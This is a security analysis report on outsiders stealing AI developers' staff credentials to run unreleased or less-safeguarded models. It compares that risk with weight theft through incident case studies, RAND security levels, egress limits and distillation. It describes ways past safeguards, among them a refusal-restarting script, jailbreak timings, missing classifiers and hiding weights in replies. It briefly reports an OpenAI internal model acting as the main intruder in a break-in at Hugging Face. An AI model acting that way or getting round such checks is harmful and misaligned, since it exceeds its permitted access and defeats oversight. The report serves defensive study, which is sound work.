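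The value of a staff account would depend on the buyer. Someone looking for cheap coding help has little use for an unreleased model, and a reseller who sent hundreds of customers through one employee's account would risk drawing attention to it. The people who paid for sexual role-play might value a model that never refuses. One script that Sysdig recovered checked for refusals and restarted the conversation after each one. A staff account would probably be most valuable to someone who wants abilities that no public model offers and is willing to use them quietly. The market in customer accounts is weak evidence of how many such people there are. Only one case of misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and that was an attempt at distillation, or training another model on Claude's outputs.

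Customers often discover a theft through an unexpected bill. An employee is unlikely to receive one, so detecting stolen staff credentials also depends more on the developer's monitoring. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days across Mandiant's cases and 122 days in espionage cases, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). A spy who gained access when Anthropic's staff first received Mythos Preview and went undetected for 122 days could have used the model until well after its announcement.

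## Has this happened at a frontier developer?

Five incidents between 2023 and 2026 are close enough to the full scenario to compare with it, but none contains every part. In the full scenario, an outsider takes over the account of someone who works for a frontier developer, without that person's help, and uses it to run a model that the public cannot have or one with fewer safeguards than the public version. The closest incident is the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, in April 2026, but the outsiders had a contractor's help.

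The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was a different kind of incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says the main intruder was one of OpenAI's own internal models.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. A New York Times report, carried by the Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), made the intrusion public. It relied mainly on two people familiar with the incident.

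The Times's sources said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. The hacker stole information but, as far as anyone has reported, never had access to a model, so the question of whether the hacker reached one with reduced safeguards doesn't arise. The Times did not report whose account the hacker used, how long the intrusion lasted or who discovered it.

The hacker may have been in the forum while OpenAI was running an unreleased model elsewhere in the company. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after roughly six months of internal use, and executives told staff about the intrusion in April. Either the separation between the forum and the system running the model held, or the hacker never tried to cross it.

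The executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also took the hacker for a private person and knew of no links to any foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security and did not inform the FBI. The Times report came about fifteen months after the staff meeting.

Some employees were more worried, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed a technical programme on the safety of future AI. He wrote to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. He said it was for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it.

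This argument was about stolen secrets, and few people then worried much about an outsider simply using a model. As late as June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned the company's latest technology. Less than two years later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of what it could do. An intruder who reached a model in 2023 would have gained much less than one who did so in 2026.

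The forum may have been more useful for preparing access theft. An outsider with a stolen account still has to find out which internal models exist and where they run, and a forum where researchers discuss their newest work is a good place to learn that. Nobody has reported that the 2023 hacker used the information this way, but similar leaked information did help the group that reached Mythos Preview.

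### Two exposed keys at xAI

In 2025 a member of the technical staff at xAI, the maker of the Grok models, left an API key in a public GitHub repository. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that anyone who found the key could send requests under the employee's identity. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for exposed secrets, found that the key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models, as well as the public ones.

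Several of these were unreleased or experimental versions of Grok. Others seem to have been made for use inside Musk's companies. xAI appeared to have fine-tuned some of them on data from SpaceX or Tesla, and one was named "tweet-rejector", which suggests it was a filter for posts on X.

The exposure therefore probably offered less of a gain in ability than the number 60 suggests. The unreleased models that GitGuardian named belonged to the Grok 2 generation, and xAI had already launched Grok 3 in February 2025. A thief could have used models unavailable to the public, but the ones GitGuardian named were probably not much more capable than the public models, if at all.

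The bigger danger may have been the data used to train the models. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who first publicised the leak, thought xAI had probably trained the private models on proprietary data and that they might reveal details of internal projects. He saw no indication that the key exposed government or user data. Someone who steals access to a model can therefore learn some of the company's secrets even if the model gives them no dangerous ability.

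Carole Winqwist of GitGuardian also worried that an attacker with direct access to the models and the systems behind them could tamper with a model or try to plant code. The key allowed queries, but it may not have allowed changes, and nobody has reported that it did. It is also unclear whether the private models had the same refusals and filters as the public versions of Grok.

The key stayed valid for at least 59 days after GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025. It still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. The security team told GitGuardian to report the problem through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. A few hours later the repository disappeared from GitHub.

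Taking down a repository makes a key harder to find, but anyone who has already copied the key can keep using it until the company revokes it. KrebsOnSecurity did not report when xAI revoked the key, and neither the company nor the employee responded to its questions.

In a second exposure, on 13 July, Marko Elez published code containing another xAI key. Elez worked for DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting project associated with Musk. The key gave access to over four dozen models, all under development at xAI, according to CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key*. The figure again came from GitGuardian.

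Someone emailed Elez about the mistake, and the key was reportedly taken down shortly afterwards. But researchers found that it still worked the next day, at least a day after he published it. The first key is known to have worked for much longer, but it isn't known when either key stopped working.

As Elez's government job shows, people who aren't on a developer's list of employees may hold keys to its unreleased models. In both cases, the key kept working after the person who made the mistake was told about it. In the first case, GitGuardian alerted the employee, and xAI's security team may not have known about the problem for two months.

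No misuse of either key is known. This is only mildly reassuring, because attackers search public code for keys in bulk, and xAI would have the best record of who used these two. The exposures show that someone could have stolen access at xAI, for weeks in the case of the first key, but not that anyone did.

### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. On the same day, a handful of people in a private Discord chat began using it without permission. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

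Members of the channel collect information about unreleased AI models and, according to Gizmodo, use bots to look for clues on GitHub. The Next Web reports that they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The story therefore has some evidence beyond the group's own claims, although most of the details come from an anonymous source in the group.

One member of the group worked for a company that Anthropic used as a contractor. Tom's Hardware reports that this person used their work access to enter the environment where Mythos Preview was running, then gave others access to the model. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed* also describes the group as relying on a contractor's credentials.

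The contractor's job apparently didn't include permission to use Mythos Preview. If so, the contractor was an insider who exceeded the access Anthropic had granted, while the other members were outsiders using access the contractor had shared. The outsiders' use was access theft through a lent login. Nobody had to trick the contractor or steal anything from them, so the case doesn't show how well Anthropic protects its workers' accounts against thieves.

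**The Mercor breach.** The group also had to guess the model's location, which its members did using information about Anthropic's past practices. Other hackers had obtained that information from Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI. Kyars (2026) notes that Mercor had confirmed that it was affected by a supply-chain incident, in which attackers reach many companies through software they all use. The attackers claimed to have terabytes of source code and databases, as well as data about Mercor's private network.

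The group reached the model by combining the contractor's access with information leaked from Mercor. The leaked information did not let the group log in, but the access alone may not have been enough to find the model. Ines, the researcher in the earlier example, had some protection because a thief would not know which internal model names were worth trying. The Mercor breach suggests that this protection is weak, since a developer's suppliers may have the same information, and the developer doesn't control how well they protect it.

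The source told Bloomberg that the group was interested in playing with new models, "not wreaking havoc with them". Members said they had not used Mythos Preview for cyberattacks. According to *Discord hackers accessed Anthropic Mythos AI by vendor and URL guessing*, a forum post that relays Bloomberg's reporting, they had built simple websites with it.

The group's description of its behaviour as harmless is plausible, because its members belonged to a channel for enthusiasts and inviting a journalist to watch would be odd during a hacking campaign. But people who have broken a company's rules have an obvious reason to describe their behaviour that way. According to the same post, the group also claims access to other unreleased Anthropic models. That claim is unconfirmed, but if true, it would make the case considerably more serious.

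**Detection and duration.** When Bloomberg published its report, the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment. This wording, like Yellow's headline, suggests that the company learned of the access from the press, though it might have noticed something earlier and chosen not to mention it.

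Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor environment. This matters for the risk that intruders might move further into the company and copy the weights. It is much less informative about access theft, because the group already had the model access it wanted. A person can ask a model for help with a cyberattack without touching any other system.

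The investigation was still under way when these reports appeared, and none of them gives its outcome.

None of the April reports establishes whether the model had its usual safeguards. Even the approved partners were using Mythos Preview before Anthropic had finished the protections it wanted for a general release, so there was no public version to compare it with.

Later disclosures may answer part of the question. As described earlier, a few contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and reached the model without its biological classifiers. This is probably the incident in the April reports, since the model, the season and the involvement of contractors all match. But those reports contain too little detail to be sure, and there could have been two groups.

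If it was the same incident, outsiders had access to a restricted model with one of its safeguards missing. The lack of evidence of harm would also be less reassuring, because if the group came in through one of the contractor platforms where the same setting had turned off logging, Anthropic might have had no record of the group's exchanges with the model. But nothing in the reporting shows that the group used a helpful-only version.

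David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access to Mythos and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also argued that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had.

The first claim is reasonable, though this leak came from a contractor, not one of the partners. The second claim is a guess. The Discord group had a member with the right job and some useful leaked information, and a spy agency would need something equivalent. But a spy agency has more ways to recruit a contractor than a chat group does, and it would not reveal its access to the press, as the group did by sending screenshots to Bloomberg.

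### The Hacktron research at OpenAI

In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron took over OpenAI employees' accounts and reached one of the company's internal code repositories. They were looking for flaws to report, and took care not to view sensitive information. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes two weaknesses. A flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum let the researchers take control of the forum's server. A second flaw, in OpenAI's own sign-in system, let them get from the forum into the accounts that people who had logged in to the forum held on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

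The second weakness mattered more, because control of a help forum shouldn't affect anyone's main account. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, stresses that the fault was in how OpenAI handled identity, and that an intruder who controlled any other service using the same sign-in could have done the same thing. Users were vulnerable if they had ever logged in to the forum, as many members of the public and some OpenAI staff had, even if they clicked on nothing and made no mistake.

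The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026) reports that the researchers took over several employees' accounts. Bradbury and CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) mention access to one employee's account. These versions could both be true if the researchers took over several accounts and used only one to reach the code.

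That employee's Codex account was connected to OpenAI's private area on GitHub, so the researchers did not need a separate GitHub password. To prove their access without reading the source code, they told the employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to a documentation file in an internal repository. Then they stopped and reported the flaws.

This is very close to the earlier example in which a thief takes over Ines's coding agent and can use every system the agent already has access to. A hostile intruder could have told the agent to search the code for secrets, or proposed a harmful change. The public accounts don't show whether OpenAI's review process would have caught such a change.

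The researchers reached the repository less than 72 hours after they began looking at the forum on 23 July. Claude Opus 4.8 helped them find the forum flaw but could not produce a reliable exploit. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and with its help they had a reliable exploit by the next morning.

A public model, with its release safeguards on, helped outsiders get into staff accounts at a rival developer. Trent reasonably warns against giving Claude too much credit, since the researchers chose the target, found the sign-in weakness and decided what to do with it. Still, the whole campaign used less than $3,000 worth of AI, even though Hacktron also tested many other companies' systems for the same family of flaws.

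OpenAI seems to have learned of the takeover from the people who carried it out. Trent relays Hacktron's claim that only one company, Shopify, noticed any of the testing across the wider campaign. OpenAI responded quickly, confirming a fix for its part of the problem about 14 hours after the report, but a real attacker would not have reported the takeover.

OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on 1 September for the weakness in OpenAI's own systems. The forum software was outside the scope of the bounty programme. The researchers published their account in mid-September.

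Trent assumes a criminal buyer would have offered far more than this payment for the same access. Nobody knows the real market price, but a bounty of this size works only if researchers who could sell such a finding for much more are honest. On 6 November, OpenAI announced that Hacktron would test the security of connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*, 2026).

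These reports don't establish whether the researchers could have used unreleased or less restricted models. OpenAI had unreleased models that summer. An employee's ChatGPT account might offer some of them, or it might offer only what a paying customer gets, with internal models behind a separate login. Because ChatGPT and Codex are public products that staff also use, controlling an employee's account on them doesn't prove access to everything the employee can run at work.

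The researchers didn't need to find out which models appeared in those employees' accounts, because the code repository was enough to prove their point. But a company worried about access theft would find a list of those models at least as interesting as the change to the documentation file.

### How close each case came

| Case | Whose access | Restricted model | Reduced safeguards | Known duration | Missing from the full scenario |
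|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Not reported | None reached | Does not apply | Not reported | Access to a model |
| First xAI key, 2025 | A technical employee | At least 60 private models within reach | Not reported | At least 59 days | An outsider who used the key to run a model |
| Second xAI key, 2025 | A DOGE staffer | Over four dozen within reach | Not reported | At least a day | An outsider who used the key to run a model |
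| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor in the group | Used | Possibly no biological classifiers | At least two weeks | An account owner who had not agreed |
| Hacktron, 2026 | Several OpenAI employees | Not reported | Not reported | Under 72 hours to reach the code | Known access to a restricted model |

Between them, the Mythos Preview and Hacktron cases cover most of the full scenario. The Discord group used a restricted model, but had a willing contractor. The Hacktron researchers took over accounts whose owners had done nothing wrong, but have not been reported to have used a restricted model. The two cases together do not establish that the full scenario will eventually happen.

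These cases come from different companies, so they don't show that the whole route would work at any one of them. Anthropic's staff accounts may be harder to take over than OpenAI's were in July, and OpenAI may keep its internal models further from its employees' ordinary accounts. But each step has now worked at a leading developer, and the people who carried them out were a group of hobbyists and a team of three. In September, Anthropic described failed attempts on an unreleased Claude model, which show that at least one criminal wants this kind of access.

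The reported harm is small. The 2023 hacker took design details, and in the other four cases nobody has shown that an outsider used a model to hurt anyone. But the table would probably not include a thief who secretly used a staff account, because the developer was not the first to tell the public in any of the five cases. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion from people who spoke to the Times, of the xAI keys from security researchers, of the Mythos Preview access from a member of the group, and of the OpenAI account takeovers from Hacktron.

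## How does stolen access compare with stolen weights?

None of the reports on those five incidents describes anyone copying a model's weights. Stealing weights and stealing access both let the thief use a frontier model, but the obstacles differ, and so does what the thief keeps afterwards.

| | Access theft | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | One working staff credential may be enough | The thief must reach the weight files and get them out |
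| Data moved | Kilobytes per exchange | Hundreds of gigabytes or more |
| Visibility to the developer | Every request reaches the developer's servers, but under an employee's name | The copying may show up; later use does not |
| Revocation | The developer can end the session or close the account | The developer cannot take the copy back |
| Limits on volume | The account's limits | The thief's own hardware |
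| Altering the model | Only if the account has fine-tuning rights | Unrestricted |
| Cost of running it | The developer pays | The thief pays |
| Lasting benefit | Saved answers, and anything trained on them | The model, as it was on the day of the theft |

Running a stolen model costs fairly little. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated the computing cost of running a leading model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), or less than $7 per million words. But a weight thief first needs machines that can hold the whole model, which a government has but a hobbyist usually doesn't.

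An interrupted theft of access can still be useful, because the thief gains something from the first answer, whereas half a file of weights may be worth little. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a partial copy is far less valuable than a full one. But many models consist partly of specialised components that handle different inputs, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

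### How much data has to leave

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so its weights take up about 1 terabyte. Suppose also that the developer has set an egress limit, which caps how fast data may leave a protected system, at 1 megabyte per second. Even a thief who used the entire allowance undetected would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to copy the weights.

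A long exchange with the model might come to 20 kilobytes, or a little over 3,000 words. Transferring it under the same limit takes a fiftieth of a second. Fifty million of these exchanges would equal the weights in size.

The theft could take less than 11.6 days. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs only four bits per parameter, which would halve the time. Brown and colleagues found that heavier compression could shorten some thefts from months to days.

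For systems that have to withstand state hackers, RAND suggests a stricter limit, capping all outgoing data at perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the model in this example, that is about 1.6 kilobytes per second, more than 600 times as strict as the previous limit. Copying the weights at that rate would take 20 years, but a thief using stolen access could still get the 20-kilobyte exchange out in about 13 seconds.

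*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) states that limits on outbound data assume the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. When that holds, a limit can block theft of the weights but still let answers through, and answers are all that someone with stolen access wants. The developer can't lower the limit far enough to block the answers too, because its own staff need them.

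Some defences check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume. A thief who controls a server might try to hide pieces of the weights inside the model's ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced those replies, since hiding data in them changes them. This check would not detect an outsider using a stolen session token to access the account of Ines, the researcher in the earlier example, because the model's replies would be genuine.

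Even when the data is hidden, such checks work best on large thefts. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that some very slow leaks escaped detection over 250 responses. Such leaks might be too slow to copy the weights in bulk, but they could still expose a small secret, such as a password.

RAND's experts disagreed about how well output limits protect against the theft of weights. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and bound to disrupt legitimate work.

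### RAND's security levels

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal weights and defines five security levels. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop and includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | An example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of who accessed the weights |
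| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Output limits built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network |

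In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a co-author of the Delaney paper, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. It adds that some of Anthropic's measures go further, including egress limits, but that Anthropic enforces those limits in its network, while SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

RAND's levels are a poor guide to a company's protection against access theft, because the report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It mentions the misuse of legitimate interfaces as an important problem outside its scope. When RAND's experts rated how feasible each attack was, they counted an attack as successful only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. Spending months questioning an unreleased model would not have counted, unless the outsider used the answers to imitate it.

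The login rules reflect the same priority. From SL2 upwards, anyone who interacts directly with the weights must use a hardware key, and do so again after a short period such as 60 seconds. That would hinder someone with a stolen session token. But RAND's definition of these sensitive interactions excludes inference, so the rule would not protect Ines's chat page.

SL3 also limits how many people can handle the weights. At most 100 may run their own code on them under an output limit, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. RAND gives no such number for people who only send the model questions, since anyone can do that with a public model.

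Some SL3 measures do help against access theft. RAND recommends that developers monitor queries for dangerous content and unusual patterns, block the worst queries, and give sufficiently capable models no separate interface that escapes this monitoring. A staff endpoint without classifiers or logs would break that last rule, so a company that followed it strictly would have much less for an access thief to find. RAND also expects the measures against insiders to help against outsiders who pose as insiders.

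Another SL3 measure limits how much inference each credential can request. RAND calculates that extracting the weights through the model's answers would probably take months even at 100 tokens per second. But at that rate, someone with a stolen credential could still get about 6.5 million words a day, far more than a person could read.

Later work pays more attention to information other than weights. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because an attacker could use them to imitate the model. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

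Their design would also prevent most of the access theft described so far. Staff would use the most sensitive models from inside secured buildings, on a network with no outside connections, so a stolen session token would be useless to someone in another country. An insider, or an intruder who got onto the isolated network, could still query the model, because the design allows queries to cross into the enclosure that holds the weights.

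RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the original framework to knowledge of how to build advanced models. It describes 44 kinds of attack and five new levels of protection. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can reveal some of it in a brief conversation or by leaving it visible on a screen. It resembles a model's answers more than its weights, because a small amount can be valuable and a limit on data volume won't stop it from leaking.

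### Are internal models any easier to steal?

Delaney and colleagues set outsiders aside because they think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one and, in a footnote, "possibly harder". This is plausible if stealing means copying the weights. Both sets of weights are on the developer's servers, and the servers that run a public model also have to accept requests from the internet.

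Even for copying, though, an internal model can be at greater risk than a public one that is just as hard to copy, because a thief has more reason to try if the internal model is better. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper, where they expect a widening gap between internal and public models to make the internal ones more attractive targets.

The argument is weaker for stolen use. A stolen account for a public model rarely gets people a better model than they could pay for, while stolen access to an internal model gets them something they cannot buy. Internal deployment therefore gives outsiders a new reason to break in, even if breaking in is hard.

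Stealing access may not be especially hard. At SL3, RAND would let 20 people copy the weights, while a model that helps a company with its daily work might have hundreds or thousands of users, each with a credential that someone could steal. But an internal model, unlike a public one, doesn't have to be reachable from almost anywhere. If a developer restricted its internal models to company devices on a closed network, stealing access to them could be very difficult, and "possibly harder" might be true of access theft as well.

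Anthropic's arrangements were not that strict in April 2026, when the Discord group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor. Delaney and colleagues would count that case because an insider took part, but not the Hacktron takeover at OpenAI, because the employees were not involved.

The later essay by their co-author comes closer to recognising the problem. It argues that developers should protect riskier internal models more strongly than their public ones, and calls the Mythos Preview breach perhaps the most significant of Anthropic's recent security lapses. No one is known to have copied weights in that breach. But the essay's list of questions for a risk assessment includes what malicious actors might do with a model "were it to be exfiltrated" and omits what they might do by using it on the developer's own systems.

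The footnote is a reasonable basis for leaving weight thieves out of a guide to internal use, but not for leaving out people who want to use the model.

### Turning answers into a model

Someone with stolen access can use distillation to copy some of the strong model's abilities into a model of their own. They send the strong model many questions and train a weaker model on the answers. They can also have the strong model grade the weaker one's work. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. When an outsider does it, the new model runs on the outsider's hardware, so cutting off their access doesn't affect it.

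The largest known campaigns used accounts that the distillers set up under false pretences. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

At 20 kilobytes each, 16 million exchanges would total 320 gigabytes, about a third of the size of the model in the earlier example. Real exchanges may be much shorter or longer, but distillation on this scale can move a lot of data. An egress limit would still have been little use, because the data left in the ordinary replies that the service sends all day.

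Anthropic looked for patterns and found huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities, as well as groups of accounts with coordinated timing and shared payment methods. When it banned accounts, new ones replaced them. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

The campaigns continued after February. A Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), relays Anthropic's accusation that people linked to Alibaba used about 25,000 fake accounts for over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a trade-press story, lists illegally obtained API keys among the ways the distillers gained access. If that is right, some of this distillation already relies on access stolen from customers.

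Brown and colleagues write that models distilled through queries alone typically perform significantly worse than the original. But in a joint advisory issued in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and said it had made their models faster and cheaper to build.

Both could be true, since a distilled model can be worse than its teacher and still much better than what its makers would have built alone. It is unclear how much better. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

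**What could one staff account yield?** Suppose a thief takes over Ines's account and runs it day and night at RAND's example rate of 100 tokens per second. At roughly 4,400 tokens per 20-kilobyte exchange, the account could manage almost 2,000 exchanges a day. The thief would collect about 27,000 exchanges in 14 days, the median time that intruders went undetected in Mandiant's 2025 cases, and about 240,000 in 122 days, the median for espionage.

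That is more than DeepSeek's reported total, but only 1.5% of the exchanges in the three campaigns together. The estimate is also optimistic, because an account in use around the clock should attract attention, and a thief who loses it can't simply register another. One staff account is therefore a poor way to distil a general-purpose model.

Stolen staff access might be more useful for the narrow purpose of training a model on blocked subjects. The average fraudulent account in the February figures produced about 670 exchanges, all subject to the safeguards on public models. An account exempt from classifiers could supply answers on blocked subjects that thousands of public accounts could not, and a model trained on those answers would probably have no safeguards of its own.

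A staff account might also show more of the model's reasoning than a customer account. Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers, which suggests that customers can't see all of it. It isn't public whether staff can see the rest, but if they can, each exchange through a staff account would be more useful for distillation.

Many people who stole access would not be interested in distilling the model. Someone who asked 50 questions a day for two weeks would collect 700 exchanges, or about 14 megabytes. That is very little data for training a model, but it could be plenty for someone who needs help with one project.

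### Why weight theft may still be worse

A developer that discovers access theft can end the session, read whatever logs it kept and try to work out what the thief learned. Once the weights have been stolen, the developer can't monitor the copy, add a classifier to it or switch it off. Brown and colleagues recommend hidden watermarks, which could help to prove where a stolen model came from but would not recover it.

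The thief can also train the copy to stop refusing requests. Delaney and colleagues note that the thief could use it to automate their own AI research. A government with a data centre could run far more copies at once than one employee's account would allow. It could also train them on secret data that it would be unwise to send to an American company's servers.

Secrecy is a large part of the advantage of stolen weights. A spy who uses a stolen account has to send their questions to the developer's computers. If the developer keeps logs and later finds the intrusion, those questions might reveal the spy's targets and methods. Someone running stolen weights on their own machines doesn't take this risk.

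Stolen weights can also spread well beyond the original thief. By 2024, RAND knew of one or arguably two leading models that had leaked and could not be recalled, and it cites reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Once a model's weights are online, anyone with suitable hardware can use them, including people who could never have carried out the theft. Someone who steals access can share a login or publish the model's answers, but the developer can still stop the model from giving them new answers.

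Stolen weights go out of date. Someone who copied Mythos Preview in March 2026 would not have received Mythos 5 in June, but someone with a stolen account might have gained access to it automatically. Distillers seem to want the newest model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

A stolen model can still do harm after a better one appears. If it could give meaningful help with a biological weapon in March, it could still do so in December, and the thief would have had nine months to improve it. Its hacking ability may lose value faster, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the same flaws.

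For these reasons, one successful weight theft would probably do more damage than one successful access theft, and far more if the thief had a data centre. The difference is smallest for a thief who needs only a few answers, because they would gain little from keeping the model. An employee's account would probably also be much easier for them to steal than a terabyte of weights.

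## Do weaker internal safeguards enlarge what a breach exposes?

If a stolen staff account reaches a model with the same safeguards as the public version, the thief gains at most a better model. If the safeguards are off, the thief can also get help that the developer does not offer to the public.

The argument that weaker internal safeguards make a breach worse has five premises:

1. Some staff accounts and endpoints reach models with reduced safeguards.
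2. Outsiders can obtain that access.
3. They can do harm before the developer cuts them off.
4. The harm exceeds what they could do with the alternatives open to them.
5. Keeping the safeguards on for staff would have prevented much of it.

All five steps have to hold. There is good evidence that some staff use models with reduced safeguards. The comparison with alternatives is the most doubtful step, because an attacker can sometimes do the same job by tricking a public model or using a downloaded one. Keeping the safeguards on would make little difference for a few accounts that have permission to switch them off.

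### One stolen account, four cases

Suppose an outsider controls the account of Ines, the researcher in the earlier examples, for 72 hours from Friday evening. The outsider wants to break into a hospital's network and has questions about producing a dangerous virus. Their advantage over an ordinary customer depends on which model the account can reach and whether that model's safeguards are on.

| | Release safeguards on | Release safeguards off |
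|---|---|---|
| Released model | Free use under Ines's name | Help that the public version blocks |
| Unreleased model | Better help with whatever the safeguards allow | Better help with everything, including blocked subjects |

An outsider who uses stolen staff credentials to reach a released model with its safeguards on gets only what they could have bought. They gain something new if the model is unreleased, its safeguards are off, or both.

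Hypothetical numbers can show how much an outsider gains from greater capability and how much from missing safeguards. Suppose the outsider attempts 100 harmful tasks. The released model can do 40 of them and the unreleased model 60, and safeguards block nine in ten of the tasks each model can do. With safeguards on, the outsider completes 4 tasks with the released model and 6 with the unreleased one. With safeguards off, they complete 40 and 60.

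Removing the safeguards adds 36 tasks on the released model and 54 on the unreleased one. Switching from the released model to the better, unreleased one adds only 2 tasks with safeguards on but 20 with them off.

If the safeguards stop only one task in ten, the outsider completes 36 tasks with the released model and 54 with the unreleased one, even with the safeguards on. Most of the gain therefore comes from the better model.

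How much an intruder gains from weaker safeguards depends on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies (2025) reports that it took about five hours to get past safeguards on biological misuse, but ten minutes for other harmful content. Someone who wants help with a virus therefore gains a lot from missing safeguards, while someone who wants persuasive spam already meets few obstacles and would gain much only from a better model.

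The gap in hacking ability between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is the closest measure of the effect of missing safeguards alone, because the two share the same weights. An outsider who moved from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 would gain all of that extra hacking ability without getting a more capable underlying model.

The gain from a more capable model can also be large. In spring 2026, AISI described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as only the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by early December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest practice network AISI had built. An outsider who reaches an unreleased model gets this kind of progress weeks or months early.

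Davies found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, so a developer can't assume that an unreleased model will be harder to jailbreak just because it is more advanced.

Delaney and colleagues treat either greater capability or fewer safeguards as enough reason for a developer to report on an internal model.

### Who uses models without safeguards?

OpenAI writes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that research work such as training and testing often lacks the classifiers and safety training that protect its products. Anthropic put biological classifiers on Mythos Preview but allowed exemptions, with controls on who could have one.

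The problem is narrower if, as a developer could argue, these models mostly undergo automated tests in isolated environments and can't be reached from a staff chat page. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff, for example, used the research prototype behind the incident. However, isolation restricts what a model can reach, not who can send it requests, and someone needs access to set up the tests. Exemptions have also extended well beyond researchers, including to roughly 50,000 contractors whom Anthropic exempted by accident.

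It is harder to show that outsiders can obtain an exempt account, which may be better protected than most. Researchers have taken over staff accounts at OpenAI, and a group of outsiders has used a restricted model at Anthropic. But nobody has publicly documented an outsider reaching a model with reduced safeguards through an account whose owner did not cooperate.

Contractors obtained a key that gave access to Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers, which is the best evidence that this protection can fail. They were insiders, but an outsider with one of their logins could presumably have found the same key.

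### Three days of help with a virus

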